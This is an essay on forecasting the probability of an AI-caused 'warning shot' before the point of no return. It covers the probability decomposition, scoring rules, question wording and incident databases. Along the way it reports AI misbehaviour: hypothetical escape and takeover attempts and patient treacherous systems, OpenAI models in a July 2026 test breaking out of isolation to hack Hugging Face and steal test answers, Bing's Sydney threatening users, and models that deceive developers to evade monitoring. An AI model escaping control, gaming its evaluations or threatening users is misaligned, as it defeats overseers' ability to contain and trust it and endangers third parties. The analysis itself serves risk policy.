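# Forecasting the probability of an AI-caused warning shot before the point of no return

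## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that leads governments or AI companies to change course. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action would prevent the catastrophe, even if the harm is still years away. A warning shot can help only if it comes before that moment. The probability that one will come in time matters a good deal for what governments should do today.

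The probability of a warning shot matters because it affects how governments should respond to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Somebody who expects a frightening but survivable accident while there is still time to act can reasonably favour waiting, since the accident will supply the evidence and perhaps the political will, but anyone who takes the danger seriously and expects no such accident has to favour acting now.

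Both attitudes have adherents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues instead that quite plausibly no event will ever produce an adequate response, so policymakers should not wait for one. The essay also claims that building superintelligence with present understanding would kill everyone, which would be reason enough to act, but its argument about warning shots does not depend on that claim and should be considered separately. The choice has now become a practical one. According to *Let AI safety catch up*, a September 2026 editorial in The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive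 Dario Amodei called for slower development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, and President Trump dismissed the risks they described as something that "won't happen".

### Where the two terms come from

The phrase "AI safety warning shot" goes back at least to March 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, posted *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* on LessWrong. He meant an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss). This definition is looser than the one above because it requires a change in opinion but not in policy, though Kokotajlo set a high threshold by requiring that the event persuade more than half of the sceptics.

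His example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. He thought such stories implausible. He argued that only a very narrow range of capability lies between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover, and that a system in that range would probably know it and wait. The most likely exception he could think of was a system that tries anyway, even with, say, a 1% chance of success, because it has little to gain from waiting. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%.

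One reply in the thread disputed the narrow range. It argued that the claim is plausible if the frightening event has to be the capture of a country, but much less so if it is enough for an AI to kill many people or badly scare those who hear of it. The respondent expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert, and gave perhaps 10–20% to the world Kokotajlo had in mind, in which every system wants to take over and the only visible failure is a failed coup. The respondent also predicted that people will gradually eliminate the clumsy failures, leaving only the patient and treacherous ones, so the value of the earlier episodes will depend on how far people are willing to generalise from them. All these percentages are one person's guess, and nobody in the thread offered data. The exchange does show that two people can agree about the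 technology and still differ widely on the chance of a warning shot because they are counting different events.

Kokotajlo set out the second term, "point of no return", at length in the same year. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argued that people who plan around an AI takeover should care about the day on which they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This may fall years before any AI holds political power. For example, a superhuman system might still be confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. Much weaker systems might have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI persuasion tools might have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In each case the catastrophe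 has not happened and ordinary life may look normal. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a parallel point about climate change, whose effects are so delayed that the time for action can run out well before the damage arrives.

Kokotajlo also defines the point of no return a little more loosely than the definition above, as the time when influence over the outcome drops significantly rather than when it reaches zero. This puts the date earlier and leaves less time for a warning. He adds that there may be no single date, because the loss of control may be spread over several years and may have already begun.

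Companies and policy institutes have since begun to use both ideas. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI used the phrase for an incident of July 2026, in which its own models, under test with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. The company promised stricter network restrictions and closer monitoring. Whether that counts as a change of course depends on how the definition is worded. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a scale of five severity levels for loss of control over AI. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), its researchers explain the scale and use "warning shot" loosely, for signals that a monitoring system could pick up before serious harm occurs. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse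 the situation, so the scale includes something like a point of no return, though a blurred one.

### The target as a product of three probabilities

For a warning shot to come in time, three things have to be true together. A harm event must occur, meaning an AI-caused event above some stated threshold of deaths or damage. It must come early enough, which is to say before the point of no return and with time left for new policy to take effect. And policy must actually change because of it. Writing H, E and C for these three conditions, the quantity to forecast is

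P(warning shot in time) = P(H) × P(E | H) × P(C | H and E).

A probability here is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Somebody who gives a harm event a probability of 0.25 finds a bet on it exactly as attractive as a bet on drawing the one red ball from an urn of four. The upright bar means "given that", and the conditional probability of A given B is defined by P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If 30 days in a season are cloudy and it rains on 12 of those, the probability of rain given cloud is 12/30, or 0.4, however rare cloudy days are. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), and applying that rule twice gives the formula above. The formula is therefore an identity that contains no assumption about AI, so people can disagree only about the numbers that go into it.

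Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a harm event is 0.6, that such an event has a 0.5 chance of coming early enough, and that one that comes early enough has a 0.4 chance of changing policy. The product is 0.12, or about one in eight, even though none of the three inputs is especially pessimistic. The other 88% covers three outcomes that should be kept separate: a 40% chance of no harm event, a 30% chance of one that comes too late, and an 18% chance of one that comes in time but changes nothing.

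There may be several harm events. E can refer to the first alone, because if the first comes too late, so do all the others. C, and therefore the last factor, has to cover every harm event that falls within the time available, because a second disaster might move governments that did not respond to the first.

We can also use the formula to sort what people have written about warning shots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria for a successful warning shot. "Likely" corresponds to the first factor and "timely" to the second. The other six concern the third: the event should be visceral, sudden and unexpected; people should attribute it to AI; it should make them hostile to further AI development rather than keener on it; and a policy response should be ready. The following sections discuss the three factors in order.

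One complication concerns the use of the number. The 40% chance of no harm event includes worlds in which AI simply turns out to be safe, and in those worlds nobody needs a warning. For the choice between waiting and acting, the relevant figure is the probability of a warning shot in time given that a catastrophe is otherwise on the way. Call it w. Suppose that the catastrophe is on the way with probability 0.1, that it would cost 100 units, and that a restriction on AI development would avert it at a cost of 1 unit, whether governments impose it now or after a warning. Acting now costs 1. Waiting has an expected cost of

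0.1 × [w × 1 + (1 − w) × 100],

and the two are equal when w is about 0.91. Under these assumptions somebody who is 80% sure of a timely warning should still act now. If the danger is 1% instead of 10%, though, waiting is never the worse choice, whatever w may be. The sum leaves out the damage done by the warning shot itself, the possibility of false alarms, and whatever governments would learn in the meantime about which restrictions work. It is only meant to show that "a warning shot is likely" does not by itself justify waiting, and that "a warning shot is unlikely" does not by itself justify acting.

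### Base rates, hazard rates and keeping score

To estimate numbers such as 0.6 or 0.4, forecasters usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 6 out of 40 past industrial disasters had led to a new national law, the base rate would be 15%. A forecaster who counts nuclear accidents will get a different figure from one who counts software failures, and they can't settle by arithmetic which class to use.

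Since the second factor is about timing, a forecaster also needs a way to spread probability over the years. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of getting through five years without the event is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that it happens within the five years. Hazard rates can change over time, and if the hazard from AI grows as systems become more capable, more of the total probability falls in the later years, when a warning is least useful.

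Forecasts also need checking. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given 10% happens. Calibration is necessary but not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules therefore reward forecasts that are both calibrated and bold. The Brier score is the squared error (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

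Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and announces p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is best. The same calculation works for the logarithmic rule.

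The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat rare events differently. Say one forecaster gave an event 10%, another gave it 1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6, so the forecaster who said 1% does twice as badly, and one who had said 0% would have an infinitely bad score. The choice of rule therefore matters for a question about disasters without precedent, where much of the disagreement is over whether a probability is 10% or 1% or less. Neither rule helps much with a single question, however. The first AI disaster will happen once or not at all, and a forecast of 12% is compatible with both. One has to judge forecasters on the many other questions they have answered, and hope that the skill carries over.

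### Why the three factors depend on each other

Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying them gives the wrong probability, because the same underlying facts affect all three. For example, fast AI progress makes a harm event more likely by putting powerful and poorly understood systems into use sooner, and it also brings the point of no return closer.

Suppose slow and fast progress are equally probable. Under slow progress, a harm event has a probability of 0.4, and if one happens, it comes early enough with probability 0.8. Under fast progress, the figures are 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging each factor separately gives 0.65 for the harm event and 0.5 for its timing, and their product is 0.325. The correct calculation multiplies within each scenario first, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for slow progress and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for fast, and then averages the results to get 0.25. The separate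 estimates overstate the chance of a timely harm event by nearly a third because a harm event is evidence of fast progress, under which the warning usually comes too late. Once a harm event has happened, the probability of fast progress rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69.

Multiplying the separate averages can also understate the answer. If only failed takeovers count as harm events, fast progress leaves less opportunity for one, because AI systems pass through Kokotajlo's narrow range sooner. Fast progress then lowers both the probability of a harm event and the probability that it comes in time. Swapping the two harm probabilities in the example gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, with an average of 0.40, which is higher than the product of the separate averages. The direction of the correction therefore depends on which kinds of harm event the forecaster counts.

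Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to measuring the speed of AI progress by the growth of the world economy. He sketches a case in which the point of no return comes before growth picks up at all, because new products and factories take years to spread while a hostile AI need only neutralise its opponents. There are still plenty of warning shots in this case, in his looser sense of smaller failures that people can learn from. The forecast depends on how fast dangerous capabilities arrive compared with how fast institutions respond, and economic statistics may measure this poorly.

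The size of the harm event also links the factors. A larger disaster would probably be more likely to change policy, which raises the third factor. But *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a severe pandemic, created with AI assistance, that could overwhelm governments while hardly slowing AI development, and so use up the time in which they might have acted. The harm event would then help bring on the point of no return, and we could be less confident that a worse disaster had come early enough. The practical remedy, as in the worked example, is to lay out a few scenarios for the pace of progress and the type of disaster, estimate all three factors within each, multiply them, and average only the products.

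## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

A probability of 0.6 for a harm event means very little until readers know which events would count, as the exchange between Kokotajlo and his respondent on LessWrong showed. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a question resolves yes or no, before anyone bets or states a probability. For a warning shot, the criteria must specify how much harm is enough, what counts as AI causing it, whether anyone must react, and the deadline.

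A higher threshold, a narrower cause, a required reaction or an earlier deadline can never raise the forecast, because every event that satisfies the stricter wording also satisfies the looser one. The forecast often falls by more than the change in wording would suggest.

### How the wording moves the number

A forecast question can take its threshold for harm from legislation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the largest AI models will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York first set its threshold at 100 people but lowered it to 50 in March 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). No deeper theory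 supports the number 50. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the same threshold. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the group adopted it because it was already in some of the laws.

What counts toward a threshold matters as much as the number. California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a chemical leak that put 60 people in hospital and killed nobody would qualify. The same leak would not qualify in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked about at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages, a hundred times the law's damage figure. A question writer who uses the law's $1 billion figure should also say whether lost business counts, because "loss of property" could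 be read either way and a software failure may cost far more in lost business than in damaged property.

A question can define the cause narrowly or broadly. Under the narrowest wordings, only a malfunction counts, where the AI does something that nobody wanted. Others also count misuse, where a person uses the AI to do harm, and the broadest count any event in which AI played a material role. Casper and his co-authors ask only about terrorism, which is misuse. SB 53 covers both misuse and malfunction. It applies when a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The model need only have contributed materially. But the law leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawyers could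 argue for years over whether a chatbot had told a poisoner anything he couldn't have found in a library.

Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* sets a much stricter test. Manifold is a website where users write questions and bet play money on the answers. This question requires a generative AI system to choose a human target and carry out a deadly strike with no person giving the final command. The strike still counts if someone was monitoring and failed to step in. The price was 11%, which is weak evidence because only five people were trading, but the criteria show how much a writer has to spell out before anyone can check whether an AI was responsible.

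Even then, the parties may dispute the facts. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2025), about the forces of Taiwan and China, requires at least two deaths across both sides combined. If it is unclear whether someone belonged to a country's forces, an accusation by any United Nations member other than China is enough. An AI question could similarly accept a published finding by, say, a national safety agency. The forecast would then be about what agencies find, which differs slightly from what happened but is much easier to settle.

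A forecast question needs a deadline, which is easy to leave out. Casper's remark that "Something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave 62% to a harm event before the end of 2050. Assuming a constant hazard from mid-2026, that is about 4% a year, or roughly 15% by mid-2030. The same belief may lead people to opposite conclusions depending on whether they hear "more likely than not" or "15% in four years". If the question also requires a reaction, the harm has to happen early enough for the reaction to follow before the deadline. It is better to give the reaction its own deadline, such as twelve months after the event.

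If events occur independently and a forecaster expects N of them in the period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

| Wording | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, within five years | 1 | 63% |
| As above, but only deaths count | 0.25 | 22% |
| As above, and only through malfunction | 0.1 | 10% |
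| As above, and a new national law follows within a year | 0.03 | 3% |
| As above, but the harm must occur within one year | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The forecaster holds the same view of AI in every row, and somebody could quote either 63% or 0.6% as that person's probability of "an AI disaster".

### Three wordings and the Hugging Face incident

Leo Gao, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defined the term in his Manifold question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* The question resolves yes if a single event directly causes several major AI organisations to change direction sharply at the same time and put substantially more effort into alignment. At least two must come from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The cumulative effect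 of several smaller events does not count. An organisation can show its change of direction by calling the event a warning shot, or something similar, and announcing new priorities, or by abruptly shifting its published research. The event need not cause any harm, and a compelling demonstration that a dangerous failure is possible would be enough.

These criteria are careful but still have gaps. One sentence refers to more than two organisations and another to at least two from the list, so a reader may take the minimum to be two or three. The list has separate entries for DeepMind and Google, although DeepMind belongs to Google, and it omits Anthropic. Gao promised to settle any ambiguity in the spirit of the question, which is sensible but means that traders were betting partly on Gao's judgement. One trader asked whether OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might count, and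 was told that it would not, because it continued a gradual trend and no single event had set it off. Another was betting less heavily against a warning shot because only two organisations had to act.

The price on Manifold was 16% in April 2025 and 18% late that year. If the traders' estimate of the monthly chance had stayed the same, the price should have fallen as the deadline approached and nothing happened. A price of 16% with eighteen months left implies a monthly chance of about 1%, while 18% with ten or eleven months left implies nearly 2%. The traders therefore seem to have roughly doubled their estimate, although there were only about seventy of them and they were betting tokens, so the change may not mean much.

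Another definition counts a warning shot as "convincing" if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. It sets a far higher bar for opinion than Gao's question does but requires no action, so a warning shot could qualify even if no parliament ever passed a law in response. To settle a question that uses this definition, someone would have to decide who counts as a policymaker and then poll them.

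The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good test case for all of these. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the models broke into the platform, essentially to steal the answers to the test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and added that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, reported that on 26 August OpenAI called the incident a warning shot for the company and for the world.

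OpenAI comes close to satisfying its own part of Gao's criteria. It used the very phrase and began to rewrite its safety rules because of the episode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It later paused training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, as Harvard Gazette notes, though a pause that answered several incidents at once would conflict with the rule against cumulative effects. On a strict reading, the incident falls short because a second organisation on the list must also change direction. Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar breakouts within days, but disclosure is not a change of direction, and Anthropic is not on the list.

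It falls much further short if the standard is a majority of policymakers. The forecasting group Sentinel recorded letters from House Democrats and fifteen Republican attorneys general, and a call by Senator Bernie Sanders for a pause.

The casualty threshold gives the clearest answer. The models' conduct matches two of the kinds described in California's SB 53, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the incident is not a catastrophe under the law, because it caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than a billion dollars in damage. It doesn't meet the Belfer Center study's criteria either, because it had no reported casualties and involved no terrorist. If the models had destroyed $2 billion of property, the incident would have met California's threshold but not the study's.

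SB 53 also has a looser category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but one requires none. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI's test was meant to elicit what happened, because the company wanted to see hacking but presumably not of its own infrastructure. Jonathan Snow, of California's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, finds it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. A threshold based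 on casualties or property loss is easier to apply than a clause about deception and test conditions, but it excludes incidents that cause neither.

So none of the forecasting definitions clearly includes an event that OpenAI called a warning shot. Under the definitions used here, it was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would become a warning shot only if OpenAI's new restrictions or later government action amounted to a change of course.

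### Whether a warning shot is an observable fact

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. One observer can therefore take the event as an alarm while another sees a minor bug that engineers will patch. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't specified which events would convince them.

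Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people found them hilarious and set them to music, and Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern expects early failures generally to look like this, because a system too weak to do damage also looks amateurish when it tries. Similarly, a small child who coldly threatens to kill somebody is funny, but only because we know how children normally turn out. Some people see the Cold War's many nuclear near misses as evidence of danger, while others think they show the danger was overblown, because no nuclear war followed. Investigators of industrial accidents also keep finding earlier warnings that people dismissed because nothing bad happened at once.

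The response to the Hugging Face incident largely supports Gwern. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the phrase "loss of human control" because she thinks people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing its assigned task. Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, blamed the humans who lowered the guardrails and kept the test running. Even those who agreed that the incident was a warning disagreed about what it warned of. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* addresses the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI also treated the incident mainly as a security matter at first, but later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed it to models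 that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A government that sees the incident as a security problem will spend money on network defence, whereas one that sees it as a misalignment problem will ask how companies train and test their models.

The attention an event receives also doesn't track the harm it does. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 that drew little reaction, although AI did most of the work and the attackers stole hundreds of millions of records. The news that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its test environment was deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July incident drew attention because the companies insisted that it mattered, though it allows that a new hacking ability may explain part of the difference. That is one writer's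 interpretation, but the Mexican case alone is a reason not to use the size of a harm as a proxy for the response.

Gwern's claim that nothing bad happens in a warning shot applies to near misses, but under the definition used here, an accident that kills 200 people can still be a warning shot. The charge of circularity does apply, because this definition includes the change of course. But a definition that looks circular is harmless in a forecast. Whether a book is a bestseller depends on what buyers do, so nobody can settle it by studying the manuscript, yet publishers still forecast bestsellers because sales can be counted. Gwern's argument does show that waiting for a warning shot is a bad plan if nobody has said beforehand what would qualify.

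A question can make the reaction countable in the same way. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied from the forecasting site Metaculus, required at least one of the three companies to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* has a deadline at the end of 2026 and doesn't count mere statements about "prioritizing safety"; three traders had it at 25%. But it defines a major company as one with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion, so an unlisted company such as OpenAI would have to qualify by revenue. Stronger reactions are less likely. In autumn 2025 Sentinel gave a 1.3% probability to an agreement between China and the United States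 on AI regulation by the end of 2026. Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* instead stated in advance that the answer would be a matter of opinion. That is honest, but with the market at 23%, a trader can't easily tell whether they are betting on how the risk will be handled or on how the question's creator will judge it.

None of these reaction questions mentions an AI-caused event, so the pause questions would settle as yes if a company paused because of its own laboratory results, with no harm to anyone. Adding the event, as Gao did, fixes this but combines the harm and the response in one question. An 18% price might come from a trader who gives a harm event a probability of 0.9 and a response to it a probability of 0.2, or from one who has the two numbers reversed. These traders would disagree about whether it is worth preparing legislation for the day after a disaster.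 If the question settles as no, neither learns from the result which of their two probabilities was wrong.

It is better to ask about the harm and the response separately. The first question covers only the harm and specifies a casualty count and a date. The second is a conditional forecast of the response, giving its probability if the harm happens. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability of both. If the harm does not happen, the site cancels the conditional question and returns all bets. The drawback is that this will happen in most years, leaving those forecasts unscored.

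### Why nobody can certify the point of no return

The remaining condition, that the event come before the point of no return, is much harder to write into a question. A judge could declare that point passed only by establishing that no available action could still prevent the catastrophe, and conclusive evidence of that arrives only with the catastrophe. Declaring that the point has not passed is no easier, because in Kokotajlo's cases ordinary life continues for years after it.

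Nor can a market reward people for being right about the catastrophe itself. Suppose a trader gives it probability q, and a dollar won after it is worth only a fraction v of a dollar today. A contract that costs π and pays $1 if the catastrophe happens breaks even when

q × v × (1 − π) = (1 − q) × π, or π = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If money keeps its value, v is 1 and the trader will pay up to q. With q at 20% and v at 0.1, the most the trader will pay is about 2.4 cents, and if nobody survives to spend the winnings, it is zero. The market would then show a tiny probability whatever its members believed. Scoring rules fail in a similar way. Someone can add up the scores only if the catastrophe did not happen, so the forecaster who said 0% always gets the best score.

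Two people can partly get round this by reversing the payments. The sceptic pays $1 now, and the believer pays back more at an agreed date if the world is still there. If q is 20%, the believer breaks even by repaying $1.25. But the repayment on a plain loan at 5% interest would be $1.28 after five years, so the parties have to agree on interest and the risk of default before anyone can infer anything about the danger from the terms. The bet also doesn't settle the date of the point of no return, because it concerns only the catastrophe.

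Forecasters therefore use proxies for the point of no return. The simplest is a calendar date, such as asking whether the harm event will happen before 2030. Everyone can agree on when the deadline has passed, and forecasters receive their scores on time, but the date isn't tied to the technology. If the point of no return comes in 2028, the question counts a disaster in 2029 that came too late to be a useful warning. If it comes in 2040, the question leaves out ten years of useful warnings. Asking about several dates helps because readers can combine the answers with their own views about timing, though, for the reasons already given, they must do this separately for each scenario of how fast AI progresses.

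A capability threshold, such as the first AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown, moves with the technology but brings back disputes over wording. On a Manifold question about the scenario *AI 2027*, a trader asked how anyone would judge whether AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree, and why the statement wasn't already true. The question's author proposed looking for an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, but admitted that the evidence on this was highly contested. Numerical thresholds avoid this dispute but may measure the wrong thing. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which an auditor can check, but no one thinks that figure marks the point of no return.

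A company can also cross a capability threshold in private. The main model behind the Hugging Face incident was used only inside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to Booth, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A question that depended on the first such escape would have closed about two months late, and only because OpenAI chose to publish. Even when there is public evidence of a new capability, its significance can be unclear. Safety experts took the incident to show that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, but useful action was still possible,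 since the company could change its rules and pause training afterwards.

A threshold of that kind is usable if the forecaster does not mistake it for the point of no return. The forecaster can choose one marker that will almost certainly come before that point and another that will almost certainly come after it. Any harm event that precedes the early marker also precedes the point of no return, and any that precedes the point of no return also precedes the late marker, so the probability of a warning shot in time lies between the answers to two questions that people can settle. The gap between those answers shows how much the forecast depends on a date that nobody can observe, so if the early marker gives 10% and the late one 60%, better wording won't close the gap.

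## Which past events to count

In early March 2019, a traveller about to board a Boeing 737 MAX could have estimated the risk of a fatal crash in two ways. The previous generation of 737s had crashed fatally about 0.2 times per million flights. The MAX had crashed once in roughly half a million flights, or two per million. Both figures were correct, but they differed by a factor of ten, and the traveller could not have determined from the flight records which one to use.

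Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the data don't determine which class is right. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only people who define probability as frequency, as is often assumed, but also those who define it as a logical relation, a physical tendency or a degree of belief, as long as their theory is specific enough to guide a decision. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. A crash then has no unconditional probability, only a probability given that the aircraft is a MAX, or given that it is a 737. This removes the question of which figure is the true one, but Hájek concedes that the traveller still has to choose one to act on.

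The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of events for which reliable statistics exist. For AI disasters the narrowest class is nearly empty, so forecasters have to use wider classes, whose events resemble AI disasters less. They calculate the rate for each class by dividing the number of events by the exposure, meaning the opportunities for the event to happen, such as years, flights or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). These rates concern only the first of the three factors, the probability of a harm event.

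### Recorded AI incidents

Two public lists cover harm that AI has already done. Contributors send news reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to do the sorting. The OECD monitor counts far more incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026.

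Part of the gap arises because the OECD monitor lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. The hazards in OECD's *AIM* for 29 September 2026 include a consultancy's forecast of job losses and a bank's warning that Meta's shopping agent might reduce Apple's revenue. The monitor also gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage of the same event is likely to appear as a new one, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges.

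The AI Incident Database is cleaner, but its growth partly reflects what its editors have been reading. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and his summer roundup reported 148 for the three months to July. The summer batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

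*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record the incident and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If an incident had an 80% chance of passing each filter, 26% of incidents would pass all six. If the chance were 50%, fewer than 2% would. A rise from 50% to 80% would therefore multiply the recorded count by about 17 with no change in the harm done.

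Even a complete count would lack a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply one for conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated, mostly from OpenAI's published figures, that such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, which may be wrong, but it illustrates how total harm and recorded incidents can rise while each use becomes safer.

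Most of these incidents are also far too small to be harm events. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that, in an early count of 346 incidents for 2025, 179 involved a faked voice, video or image of somebody and 37 involved violent or unsafe content, including cases linked to suicide. Growth in faked celebrity endorsements is not a sign of growing danger from power-grid failures. The reporting biases matter less for the largest events, because the press will notice an accident that kills sixty people, but whether AI caused it may go unnoticed or stay in dispute for years.

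On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, between 157 and 168 people died, most of them children. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as incident 1492 and describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated". There was reason to suspect this, because *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify its most important targets in Iran. Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about a thousand targets on the first day.

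The evidence about this particular target suggests that the error came from people working from an old file rather than from AI. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that human analysts compiled over many years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed the compound's change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. AI may still have sped up the campaign so much that nobody had time to check, which would count as a material contribution under a broad wording of the question. We may never know whether it did. In the case of a student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024, the US military told Airwars that it cannot tell which strikes relied on machine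 learning.

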